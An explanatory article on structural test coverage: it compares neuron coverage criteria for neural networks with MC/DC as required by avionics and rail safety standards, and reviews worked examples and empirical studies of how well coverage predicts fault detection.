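# Concolic testing and structural coverage for neural networks, compared with MC/DC in safety-critical software

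## Test coverage and neural networks: the basics

Test coverage, which programmers have relied on for decades, measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. For the most critical avionics software, the development guidance calls for a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each true-or-false condition can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. A neural network's code contains few such decisions, and its behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Since 2017, researchers have therefore been defining coverage measures that count neurons instead of lines or branches, and building tools that search for inputs to raise the count.

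*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject. According to the review, this research assumes that wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up. That assumption is still unproven after eight years, and the review lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open problems.

### Suites, oracles and criteria

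A test suite is the finite set of inputs on which a tester runs the system. An oracle is the rule for deciding whether the output for a given input is right. The oracle for a sorting routine is easy to write, since it only has to check that the items come out in order, with none lost or added. For a program that names the object in a photograph, the obvious oracle is a person looking at the photograph, which is slow and expensive.

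A coverage criterion is a list of things a test suite must exercise, and coverage is the percentage of them that it does exercise. Coverage is structural when the list consists of internal parts of the system, such as statements or neurons. Measuring coverage doesn't require an oracle, so a suite can reach 100% without anyone checking the system's outputs.

The two simplest criteria for ordinary code are statement coverage (every statement runs at least once) and branch coverage (every fork in the code goes each way at least once). Take a frost-protection routine:

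```
heater = off
if temperature < 5:
    heater = on
```

One test at 3 degrees runs all three lines, giving full statement coverage. Full branch coverage needs a second test where the comparison is false, such as one at 20 degrees. Suppose the specification called for heating below 15 degrees, but the programmer typed 5. Both tests still give the right answer and both coverage figures are 100%, but the heater wrongly stays off at 10 degrees.

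Testers measure coverage mainly to find what their tests have missed. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced neuron coverage, gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular hexadecimal number. If the input is a 32-bit number, a random test hits that value about once in four billion tries. A coverage report lists the faulty line as never having run, so the tester can write a test that reaches it. Coverage is much more reliable for finding untested code than for showing that code is correct, because a line that has run may still be wrong. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposes new coverage criteria but calls it arguable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, and claims only that high coverage can raise users' confidence.

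### A network with six neurons

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

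Sun and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden layers of three neurons. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer A1, A2 and A3, and those of the second B1, B2 and B3. All biases are zero. The weights are

```
first weights:   [[4, 0, -1], [1, -2, 1]]
second weights:  [[2, 3, -1], [-7, 6, 4], [1, -5, 9]]
```

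Each row holds the weights that leave one input or neuron, and each column the weights that arrive at one neuron. Reading down the columns gives the sums before ReLU, where a1, a2 and a3 are the values that the first layer passes on after ReLU:

```
A1 = 4*x1 + x2          B1 =  2*a1 - 7*a2 +   a3
A2 = -2*x2              B2 =  3*a1 + 6*a2 - 5*a3
A3 = -x1 + x2           B3 = -1*a1 + 4*a2 + 9*a3
```

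The example stops at the hidden layers because structural coverage mostly concerns the hidden neurons. It does not specify the final weights, which would turn the B values into scores for two labels.

Now run the input (0, 1). The first layer's sums are 1, −2 and 1. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the second layer receives 1, 0 and 1. Its sums are 2 + 1 = 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, then −1 + 9 = 8, and after ReLU they become 3, 0 and 8. A neuron whose sum passes through unchanged is on, and one whose sum ReLU has replaced with zero is off. The record of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern of the input. For (0, 1) it reads on, off, on in the first layer and on, off, on again in the second. Here it is beside two more inputs from the same paper, with the sums before ReLU:

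| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 on | −2 off | 1 on | 3 on | −2 off | 8 on |
| (0, −1) | −1 off | 2 on | −1 off | −14 off | 12 on | 8 on |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 on | 0 on | −0.1 off | 0.8 on | 1.2 on | −0.4 off |

The activation pattern determines which formula the network computes. For (0, 1), A1 and A3 are on and A2 is off, so the sum at B1 is 2(4·x1 + x2) + (−x1 + x2), which simplifies to 7·x1 + 3·x2. The same formula holds for every input with those on/off states in the first layer. Within one pattern the whole network is a linear function, and its slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off.

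A2 in the last row of the table has a sum of exactly zero, so whether it counts as on depends on the convention. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as on when ReLU leaves its value unchanged, which includes a value of zero. Pei and colleagues call a neuron active only if its output exceeds a threshold, so with the threshold at zero they would count A2 as inactive for (0.1, 0). The choice doesn't affect the network's output because, as *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) points out, both branches of ReLU give 0 at that point. But it can greatly affect the number of neurons counted as on. For the input (0, 0), every sum in the small network is zero, so all six neurons are on by the first convention and off by the second. The worked examples here follow Sun and colleagues.

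### Why ordinary code coverage carries little information here

A programmer could compute those hidden layers with a routine like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        u = bias + weighted sum of the previous layer's values
        if u >= 0:
            value = u
        else:
            value = 0
```

The routine has one decision with a single condition, so MC/DC requires only what branch coverage requires, which is that the comparison be true at least once and false at least once. The input (0, 1) produces both outcomes in one run, since A1 is on and A2 is off. That single input therefore gives 100% statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC for the routine.

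The same is true for any weights, provided that some input turns one neuron on and another off. If we change the 9 in the second matrix to −9 and run (0, 1) again, the sum at B3 drops from 8 to −10. The neuron switches off and the network computes something different, but the coverage report stays the same. It would also be the same for a network trained to recognise pedestrians and for one with random weights.

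Much real code has even less branching than this, because ReLU over a whole layer can be a single call that takes the larger of each number and zero. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that the library code for matrix operations may contain plenty of branches, but many depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's architecture determines and which stays the same across inputs. Different inputs therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches. As a result, standard fuzzers, which mutate inputs at random and keep the ones that reach new code, may get no useful signal from a network.

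Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, trained on tasks from digit recognition to malware detection, and recorded 100% line coverage of the Python code for every network. For most of the systems, a single random input was enough for full code coverage. Over the same ten inputs, the share of neurons whose scaled output exceeded 0.75 at least once ranged from 0.3%, for one of the ImageNet image classifiers, to 33.1%, for one of the digit classifiers. These results support the conclusion that line coverage is useless for telling one test suite from another on these systems. Pei and colleagues take them as evidence that neuron coverage is the better metric, but a measure can vary a lot from suite to suite and still have no connection with faults.

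The information in a code coverage figure depends on how the programmer lays out the arithmetic, which helps to explain where the neuron-based criteria come from. Suppose the programmer replaces the loop with a separate if-statement for each of the network's six neurons. The function is the same, but branch coverage now has twelve outcomes to cover. The input (0, 1) covers six of them. Adding (0, −1) brings the total to eleven, because B3 is on both times, and (0.1, 0) covers the last one by switching B3 off. Branch coverage now records which neurons the tests have switched on and off. The neuron-based criteria can be thought of as branch coverage for this longhand version of the program, which nobody writes in practice.

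Code coverage is still useful for software that contains a neural network. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) cites an estimate that glue code, which connects libraries and data sources, can make up as much as 95% of the code in some machine learning programs, and glue code has ordinary bugs. Coverage can miss bugs in this code too. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer copies the routine that builds a layer and forgets to change the parameters, so two layers share the same weights. Every line runs, so full coverage doesn't reveal the mistake, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

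The underlying reason, which Ben Braiek and Khomh start from, is that people write the rules of conventional software as code, while a machine learning algorithm infers them from data. A neural network's rules are in its weights, and its code only applies them, so tests can execute all of the code without exercising all of the rules.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for bugs

Testing needs an oracle to find errors, whether it measures coverage over code or over neurons. Sun and colleagues give an oracle for image classifiers that is simple in principle: on every possible input, the network's label should match that of a perfect human observer. They don't use it, because there are far too many inputs and paying people to label images is expensive. Even experts struggle to judge the correct output for some tasks, such as malware detection, where Pei and colleagues note that a security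 professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

The usual solution is to start from inputs that already have correct labels. A new input that is very close to a labelled one presumably deserves the same label, so no person has to check it. Many papers measure closeness by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. For example, the coordinates change by 0.1 and 0.5 between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), so the L-infinity distance is 0.5. The L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes, is 0.6. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity distance of 0.1 means that no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range, although all 784 may have changed.

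An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but gets a different label from the network. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, also require that a human would give both inputs the same label. They note that the name is a historical accident and that no adversary need be involved. In practice, the definition omits the human judgement. The oracle that Sun and colleagues use passes a new input if some correctly labelled input lies within a chosen distance b of it and the network gives both the same label. If the labels differ, the pair is an adversarial example, and Sun and colleagues count it as a bug.

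The rule is attractive because a computer can check it millions of times without help, and because the failures found this way are a safety concern. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which changing one pixel makes a network read a green traffic light as red. All the testing methods in their survey relate to this one property, which they call local robustness.

This property is narrow, though, and the distance is a rough substitute for human judgement. Turning one pixel from black to white is the largest L-infinity change possible on a 0-to-1 scale, but a person might not notice it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which distance is best. Ben Braiek and Khomh worry that inputs with tiny artificial perturbations may not resemble what a deployed system will meet. Testing this property also cannot find errors far from any labelled input. Pei and colleagues imagine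 a classifier of faces and cars that mistakes a clown for a car because of the red nose. If no labelled photograph resembles the clown, the tester has no nearby label to check against.

Their own tool uses a different oracle for that reason. It runs several networks trained for the same task and flags inputs on which their outputs differ. This allows larger changes to the input, such as darkening a whole road scene. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right on the darker one, into the guardrail. The tool cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make.

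A network can have no adversarial examples and still not be correct. For example, a network that gives every input the same label has none, but it is worthless as a classifier. The number of adversarial examples also depends on the bound b, because a looser bound counts more pairs of inputs as close. Sun and colleagues say the choice of b depends on the problem, and they plot how many of their adversarial examples fall within each distance instead of using a single cut-off.

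## What MC/DC requires and how avionics and rail standards use it

MC/DC is part of DO-178C, the main document that aviation authorities use when they approve software for commercial aircraft. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in 2011. It replaced DO-178B and kept most of that document's text. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reproduce the DO-178B definition, under which a test suite must meet four requirements:

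- It invokes every point of entry and exit in the program at least once.
- It makes every decision come out both true and false.
- It makes every condition within a decision come out both true and false.
- It shows that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision, by varying just that condition while all the others stay fixed.

A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator (such as *and*, *or* or *not*) in it, for example `temperature < 5`. A decision is the whole expression built from conditions and logical operators. It doesn't have to control a branch in the program, so `alarm = hot and pressurised` contains a decision too.

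Only MC/DC has the fourth requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues compare it with weaker criteria on the decision (A or B), where TF stands for a test with A true and B false. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, so TF and FF are enough. B is false in both tests, so they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten B. Condition coverage requires each condition to take both values, which TF and FT achieve, although the decision is true in both. TT and FF satisfy both criteria together, but they give the same results for (A or B) as for (A and B). MC/DC requires TF, FT and FF.

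### A decision with three conditions

Sun and colleagues, who model their neural network criteria on MC/DC, explain it with this decision:

```
((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c != 4)
```

Four tests achieve MC/DC for it. The numbers in the second column are examples, and any others that give the same truth values would also work.

| Test | a, b, c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
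| 1 | 1, 0, 4 | F | T | F | F |
| 2 | 5, 1, 7 | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | 1, 1, 7 | F | F | T | F |
| 4 | 1, 0, 7 | F | T | T | T |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in (a > 3), and the decision changes, so they show that (a > 3) independently affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show this for (b = 0), and tests 1 and 4 show it for (c ≠ 4).

Tests 1 and 2 alone give the decision and every condition both values. But suppose the programmer forgot (b = 0) and wrote only (a > 3) and (c ≠ 4). Tests 1, 2 and 3 would still produce the right answers. Test 4 would fail, because it is the only one in which (b = 0) should make the decision true.

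The full truth table has eight rows, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here, but those tests can miss some mistakes. If the programmer typed an exclusive *or*, which is true when exactly one side is true, all four tests would pass, because the two versions differ only when all three conditions are true and the suite skips that row. The suite skips four rows in total, and each could hold either outcome, so 16 different truth tables agree with the tests and 15 of them are wrong.

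The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Chilenski's *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion* (2001) shows that a decision with n conditions, each appearing once, needs at least n + 1 tests under the DO-178B definition. The first condition needs a pair of tests. A second condition can share one of them but also needs a new test, because its value is the same in both tests of the first pair. Each further condition likewise adds at least one test. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for the full truth table. Thirty-six conditions need at least 37, compared with about 69 billion. At 100 tests per second, the rate Hayhurst and colleagues use in an exercise, running the full table for 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years.

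Decisions of that size occur, but rarely. Chilenski counted the logical expressions in five pieces of level A avionics equipment (level A is the most critical category) from two aircraft models. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Only 42 had more than 15 conditions, and two had 36 or more.

The number of tests also depends on how the programmer writes the logic, as the coverage figure for a neural network's code does. The same decision can take up two lines:

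```
either = (a > 3) or (b = 0)
result = either and (c != 4)
```

Each line is now a decision with two conditions. Tests 1, 2 and 3 achieve MC/DC for both lines, so the tester no longer needs test 4, the test that would have caught the forgotten (b = 0), at least if the tester checks only the final result. Hayhurst and colleagues use the same three tests, with different letters, to warn that tests that achieve MC/DC for each part may not achieve it for the whole.

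### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The DO-178B definition requires changing one condition while holding every other condition fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC because only the changed condition can have caused the new outcome. The requirement cannot be met when a condition appears twice. In (A and B) or (A and C), DO-178B counts the two appearances of A as separate conditions, but changing one always changes the other.

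Masking MC/DC relaxes the rule by letting other conditions change too, provided that their changes cannot affect the outcome. In (A and B) or (A and C), a tester can set B to true and C to false. The second half is then false whatever the value of A, so switching A shows the effect of its first appearance alone. In the worked decision, all three conditions change between tests 1 and 2, but the *or* part stays true, so only (c ≠ 4) can account for the change in outcome. Masking MC/DC therefore accepts this pair for (c ≠ 4), although unique-cause MC/DC doesn't.

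Of the 64,594 Boolean functions that depend on all four of their conditions, Chilenski counts only 2,154, about 3%, that can be written so that each condition appears once. But programmers don't pick functions at random, and he concludes from the avionics code that the problem may be smaller in practice than critics claimed.

Masking can also reduce the number of tests. Under unique-cause MC/DC, each new condition costs a test. Under masking, one test with a true outcome can pair with several tests with false outcomes, and each pair can cover a different condition. Take (A or B) and (C or D), with these four tests:

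| Test | Outcome | Pairs with FFTF to show | Pairs with TFFF to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTF | true | A | C |
| FTFT | true | B | D |

FFTF and TFFF both make the decision false. The four tests cover four conditions, whereas unique-cause MC/DC needs at least five tests. In general, p tests that make the decision true and q tests that make it false form p × q pairs, so a suite for n conditions needs at least 2√n tests, rounded up. For 76 conditions, this minimum is 18 tests, compared with 77 for unique-cause MC/DC. Not every decision allows a suite that small.

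In Chilenski's calculations, the two forms were nearly equal at detecting faults, even though masking can be satisfied with fewer tests. He recommended masking, mainly because more combinations of tests satisfy it, so a suite written for other reasons is more likely to satisfy it already. A hybrid of the two forms allows masking only for coupled conditions, where changing one condition can change another.

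### Who developed MC/DC

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and Veerhusen credit John Chilenski and Steven Miller with developing MC/DC. Sun and colleagues write that NASA developed it, a common statement that NASA's own publications don't support. The usual reference is Chilenski and Miller (1994), *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, which lists Chilenski at Boeing and Miller at Collins Commercial Avionics, a part of Rockwell. According to its abstract, the criterion was meant for safety-critical software whose complicated logical expressions need thorough testing.

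The MC/DC requirement is also about two years older than the article usually credited with it. *Reasonability of MC/DC for safety-relevant software* (Kandl and Chandrashekar, 2014) traces the original definition to DO-178B, and *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Heimdahl et al., 2014) cites the same 1992 RTCA document for the certification requirement.

NASA's contribution came later and was mostly explanatory. It published the 2001 tutorial, whose four authors, including Chilenski, came from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's technical centre supported the work. NASA may have got the credit because its name was on the cover.

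### Coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The coverage requirements are cumulative, and Hayhurst and colleagues set them out for DO-178B:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
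| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

DO-178C still reserves MC/DC for level A. Developers usually measure coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code compiled from it. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering 100% of the source statements might cover 75% or less of the machine-code statements. At level A, developers must therefore also verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source.

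Under DO-178B, developers write tests from the requirements, not to raise coverage. They check that every requirement has adequate tests, and only then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues object to the phrase "MC/DC testing" because MC/DC is a measure of tests, not a way of creating them.

The frost-protection routine, where the programmer typed 5 instead of 15, shows why the order matters. A tester who works from the code picks temperatures on either side of 5 and tends to accept the program's output as correct. Working from the requirement gives the tester a reason to try 14 degrees, which exposes the error because the heater stays off. Tests written from the code also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented, because there is no code to prompt a test.

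Requirements-based tests can miss errors too, so DO-178B also calls for structural coverage. Chilenski gives the example of a program that reads three side lengths and classifies the triangle as equilateral, isosceles or scalene, or reports it as invalid. The requirements describe one validity check followed by the classification, but a programmer might classify first and then write a separate validity check for each of the three types. A tester who reads only the requirements could stop after trying one invalid triangle, when two of the three checks have never rejected an input. Code that no requirement mentions is a bigger worry, because requirements-based tests may never run it and it could do something unintended in flight.

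When the measurement shows a gap, the developer has to find out why. DO-178B lists four possible causes, each with its own remedy. Suppose no test of the frost routine has run a line that switches the heater on when the temperature sensor fails.

- The requirements describe this behaviour and the tester overlooked it. The tester adds the missing test.
- The programmer had a sensible idea that nobody wrote down. The developers correct the requirements, then test the line against the new requirement.
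- The line is dead code, left by a design error, that can never run. The developers remove it and assess whether the removal calls for further verification.
- The line is deactivated code, present on purpose but for a different configuration, such as another heater model. The developers show that it cannot run by accident or, if some approved configuration uses it, test it in that configuration.

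In Chilenski's experience, the most common cause of a coverage gap is a design or coding decision that nobody documented. He concludes that coverage is mainly a check on the development process, and that finding errors in the product is secondary. Investigating a gap can still reveal an error that every test has missed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is A and (B *xor* C), where *xor* is the exclusive *or*, but the programmer types B instead of A. Four tests that would achieve MC/DC for the correct expression all give the expected answers on the faulty one. But the coverage analysis shows a missing case for the *xor*, and an engineer who goes back to the requirement to write that test should notice the wrong letter.

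All of this depends on having a requirement to compare the code with. Nobody writes requirements for individual neurons, so there is nothing to compare an unexercised neuron with.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many in the industry also doubted that MC/DC found enough errors to justify the expense.

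### Coverage in the rail standards

European rail software has its own standards. EN 50128 covers signalling, communication and processing systems, EN 50657 covers software on board trains, and EN 50716 is their successor. They grade software by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4, with a category below SIL 1 that EN 50716 calls basic integrity. For each level, a table marks coverage measures as recommended (R) or highly recommended (HR). Verifysoft's *EN 50716 Railway Applications*, a page from a company that promotes coverage tools, gives the EN 50716 table as follows:

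| Measure | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | R | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Branch | – | R | R | HR | HR |
| Compound conditions | – | R | R | HR | HR |
| Data flow | – | R | R | HR | HR |
| Path | – | R | R | HR | HR |

The older standards make similar recommendations. In Verifysoft's *EN 50128 Railway applications*, the statement and branch rows have the same grades as in the EN 50716 table, with SIL 0 in place of basic integrity. Verifysoft's *EN 50657 Railway Applications* matches the EN 50716 table except that it gives no recommendation for statement coverage at basic integrity.

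Aviation adds one criterion at a time as the level rises and keeps MC/DC for the top level, while the rail table has the same grades for SIL 3 and SIL 4. The rail table also includes data-flow coverage and path coverage, which are not among DO-178B's structural coverage objectives. Data-flow coverage follows values from where the program sets a variable to where it uses it. Path coverage requires tests to execute every route through the code. Ten independent if-statements in a row have 1,024 routes, so full path coverage is impractical for most sizable programs.

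MC/DC has no row of its own. The closest is the third row, which Verifysoft explains differently on each page. It adds "Condition Coverage" in brackets after "Compound conditions" on the EN 50716 page, and "MC/DC Coverage" on the EN 50657 page. On the EN 50128 page, where the row is called "Composed conditions", it lists both MC/DC and multiple condition coverage (MCC), which requires testing every combination of condition values. Since the explanation varies much more than the row's name, MC/DC is probably Verifysoft's interpretation and not the standards' own term.

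A second software manual is consistent with that reading. According to its entry on *compound condition coverage*, EN 50128 strongly recommends this criterion, which requires testing every combination of conditions, at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The entry presents MC/DC as an acceptable substitute that needs fewer tests.

The number of tests required depends on the interpretation. For the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), condition coverage takes two tests, MC/DC takes four and covering every combination takes eight. A rail supplier that reports 100% coverage of compound conditions could mean any of these three criteria.

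## Evidence on whether MC/DC finds faults

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) pointed out that the aviation industry's doubts about MC/DC were hard to settle because companies had good reason to keep their test results private. The public evidence comes mainly from a probability calculation, one satellite project and experiments on programs with known faults.

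### The chance of catching a wrong expression

The analytical case for MC/DC goes back to Chilenski and Miller, and Chilenski sets out the calculation in his 2001 report. It treats a programming error as a wrong truth table. A decision with n conditions has a table of 2^n rows, and each row can be true or false, so there are 2^(2^n) possible tables. Running m different tests checks m of the rows. The other rows could hold anything, so 2^(2^n − m) tables pass every test, and all but one of them are wrong. If the programmer is equally likely to have written any table, the chance of not being caught out by an undetected error is

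```
P(n, m) = 1 - (2^(2^n - m) - 1) / 2^(2^n)
```

For the earlier decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), 15 of the 256 possible tables are wrong but pass all four MC/DC tests, so P is 1 − 15/256, or about 94%. Statement coverage may need only one test, which gives a P of about 50%, and decision coverage only two, which gives about 75%. With ten conditions and 11 MC/DC tests, P is 99.95%.

These figures depend only on the number of tests. Any four different rows of the truth table would also give 94%, whether or not they satisfied MC/DC. Chilenski acknowledges this and says it is unknown whether choosing tests by MC/DC's rules does much better than picking the same number at random.

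The assumption that all wrong tables are equally likely is also doubtful. Programmers tend to make near misses, such as typing an exclusive *or* for an *or*, which the four tests in the example don't catch. Chilenski therefore also tried the suites on mutants, which are copies of an expression or program with one small deliberate change. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests gives the wrong result. For unique-cause MC/DC, the detection rates compare with the formula as follows:

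| Conditions | Tests | Formula | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 98.4% | 92.0% |

According to the formula, MC/DC should get better at catching errors as decisions grow beyond three conditions. But for decisions with five conditions, about five times as many mutants went undetected as the formula predicts. *Comments on the probability model for the modified condition/decision coverage method* criticized the model and proposed experiments to test whether it is appropriate.

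### The HETE-2 satellite

Dupuy and Leveson tried MC/DC on the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small satellite that MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. The software had about 6,000 lines of C, and a failure could have meant losing the satellite. They first wrote tests from the specification, then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

The specification-based tests found errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large. The gaps in coverage were mostly in error-handling code, which runs only when something like a sensor fails. Most of the additional tests passed, but one crashed the code that handles an incorrect magnetometer selection. Another showed that an error on one sun sensor made the software ignore all of them. That was reasonable during a brief communication failure, but not if one sensor had broken permanently.

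Coverage also exposed an error involving the satellite's solar paddles. The software originally stored their state as 0 for stowed or 1 for deployed. The developers later switched to four bits, one for each paddle, so full deployment became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. After the paddles opened, the software therefore kept using the inertia values for a satellite with its paddles stowed. The two sets of values were so similar that the simulations looked normal. Coverage revealed the error by showing that the tests had never made the condition change value.

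It's less clear how much of this success is due to MC/DC in particular. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that decision coverage could have missed, and they say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could also have found the paddle error, although they attribute that to the expression containing an *or* instead of an *and*. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC and decision coverage are the same.

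Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study doesn't show what the testers would have found if they had spent that time writing more tests without looking at coverage. Dupuy and Leveson say that one case is not enough for definitive conclusions.

### Why the size of a suite matters

Extra tests tend to find more faults, whatever the reason for adding them. If a tester draws many random suites from the same pool, some with 10 tests and some with 1,000, the larger suites will usually have higher coverage and find more faults. Coverage and fault detection will therefore correlate, even if coverage doesn't help predict which of two suites of the same size will find more faults.

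Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the two effects in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests. Each program had 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

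When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored test suite size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was moderate to high, but among suites of the same size it was low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage. The strictest was modified condition coverage, which they call very similar to MC/DC, so the result applies to MC/DC only indirectly. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a summary of the study by It Will Never Work in Theory, concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

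*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, was presented at the same conference and seemed to contradict this. They compared suites from different projects, because developers usually have only one suite to evaluate. They found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detected, and that adding suite size to their model didn't improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes were not convinced, because coverage and size are so closely related that size may explain little once coverage is in the model.

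Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on the disagreement. With six others, they argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) that test suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters shouldn't hold it fixed. They consider sorting suites by size unrealistic, and cite earlier work in which large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage were unattainable in practice. A developer who aims for higher coverage usually reaches it by writing more tests, so holding size constant can remove part of the benefit of the coverage target.

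Suite size still matters when comparing two ways of choosing tests, because tests cost money. Chen and colleagues built suites for 231 real faults. The suites chosen to detect all mutants found more faults than those chosen for full code coverage, but they were also much larger, so this comparison alone can't show whether mutants are better targets or merely require more tests. A random suite of equal size is a useful baseline for a coverage-directed suite because it shows what the same amount of testing would find without the coverage target.

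### MC/DC suites against random suites

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) made that comparison for MC/DC, using four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of an infusion pump. All seven run in a loop, reading inputs and producing outputs at each step, so a test is a sequence of steps.

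For each system, the researchers made 250 mutants. They generated MC/DC tests with a model checker, a program that can search for input sequences meeting a coverage requirement. They removed redundant tests to obtain 50 small suites and paired each with a random suite with the same total number of steps. The table gives the median share of mutants detected when the oracle checked only the system's outputs, as is usual.

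| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random suites did better than the generated suites on all four avionics systems and much worse on the other three. Gay and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily random inputs reach the parts of a system. In the avionics systems, random tests achieved at least 93% MC/DC. Much of the behaviour of the other three appears only after a specific sequence of events, which random inputs seldom produce. The generated suites still missed more than half of the mutants in those three systems.

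### Masking and observable MC/DC

The generated suites often triggered faults without revealing them. Gay and colleagues repeated the comparison with an oracle that checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, which is usually impractical. With this oracle, the MC/DC suites for the first cockpit display system detected 88.6% of mutants, up from 18.6%. The tests were the same, so most of these faults had produced a wrong internal value that never reached an output.

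This is another form of masking, which is why three tests could achieve MC/DC for the two-line version of ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4) but miss a forgotten (b = 0). The first line stores the *or* part as `either`, and the second makes `result` true only if `either` is true and c is not 4. One test sets a, b and c to 1, 0 and 4, and another sets them to 1, 1 and 7. Both (b = 0) and `either` are true in the first of these tests and false in the second, which satisfies the requirement for (b = 0) on the first line. But c is 4 in the first test, so `result` is false regardless of `either`. If the programmer forgot (b = 0), `either` would be wrong in that test but `result` would still be right.

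Automatic test generation makes masking a bigger problem. Gay and colleagues found that the generated tests tended to be short and left most inputs at their default values, because the tool did only enough to meet each coverage requirement. The random tests varied every input and ran for up to ten steps, which gave a wrong value more chances to reach an output.

The infusion pump models also came with real faults from their development, seven in the prescription part and three in the alarm part. In the prescription part, a median of 1.8% of the tests in the generated suites failed, compared with 27.3% in the random suites, although the generated suites had been better at detecting mutants there. Gay and colleagues suggest that one reason is that most of the real faults were omissions, which leave no code to cover, such as having no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an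 infusion.

Masking probably explains more of the reversal, because the generated suites were ahead again, by 46.0% to 34.4%, when the oracle had access to internal variables. The percentage of failing tests is also an imperfect measure, since one failing test can expose a fault. Even so, the reversal is a reason to be careful with results based only on mutants.

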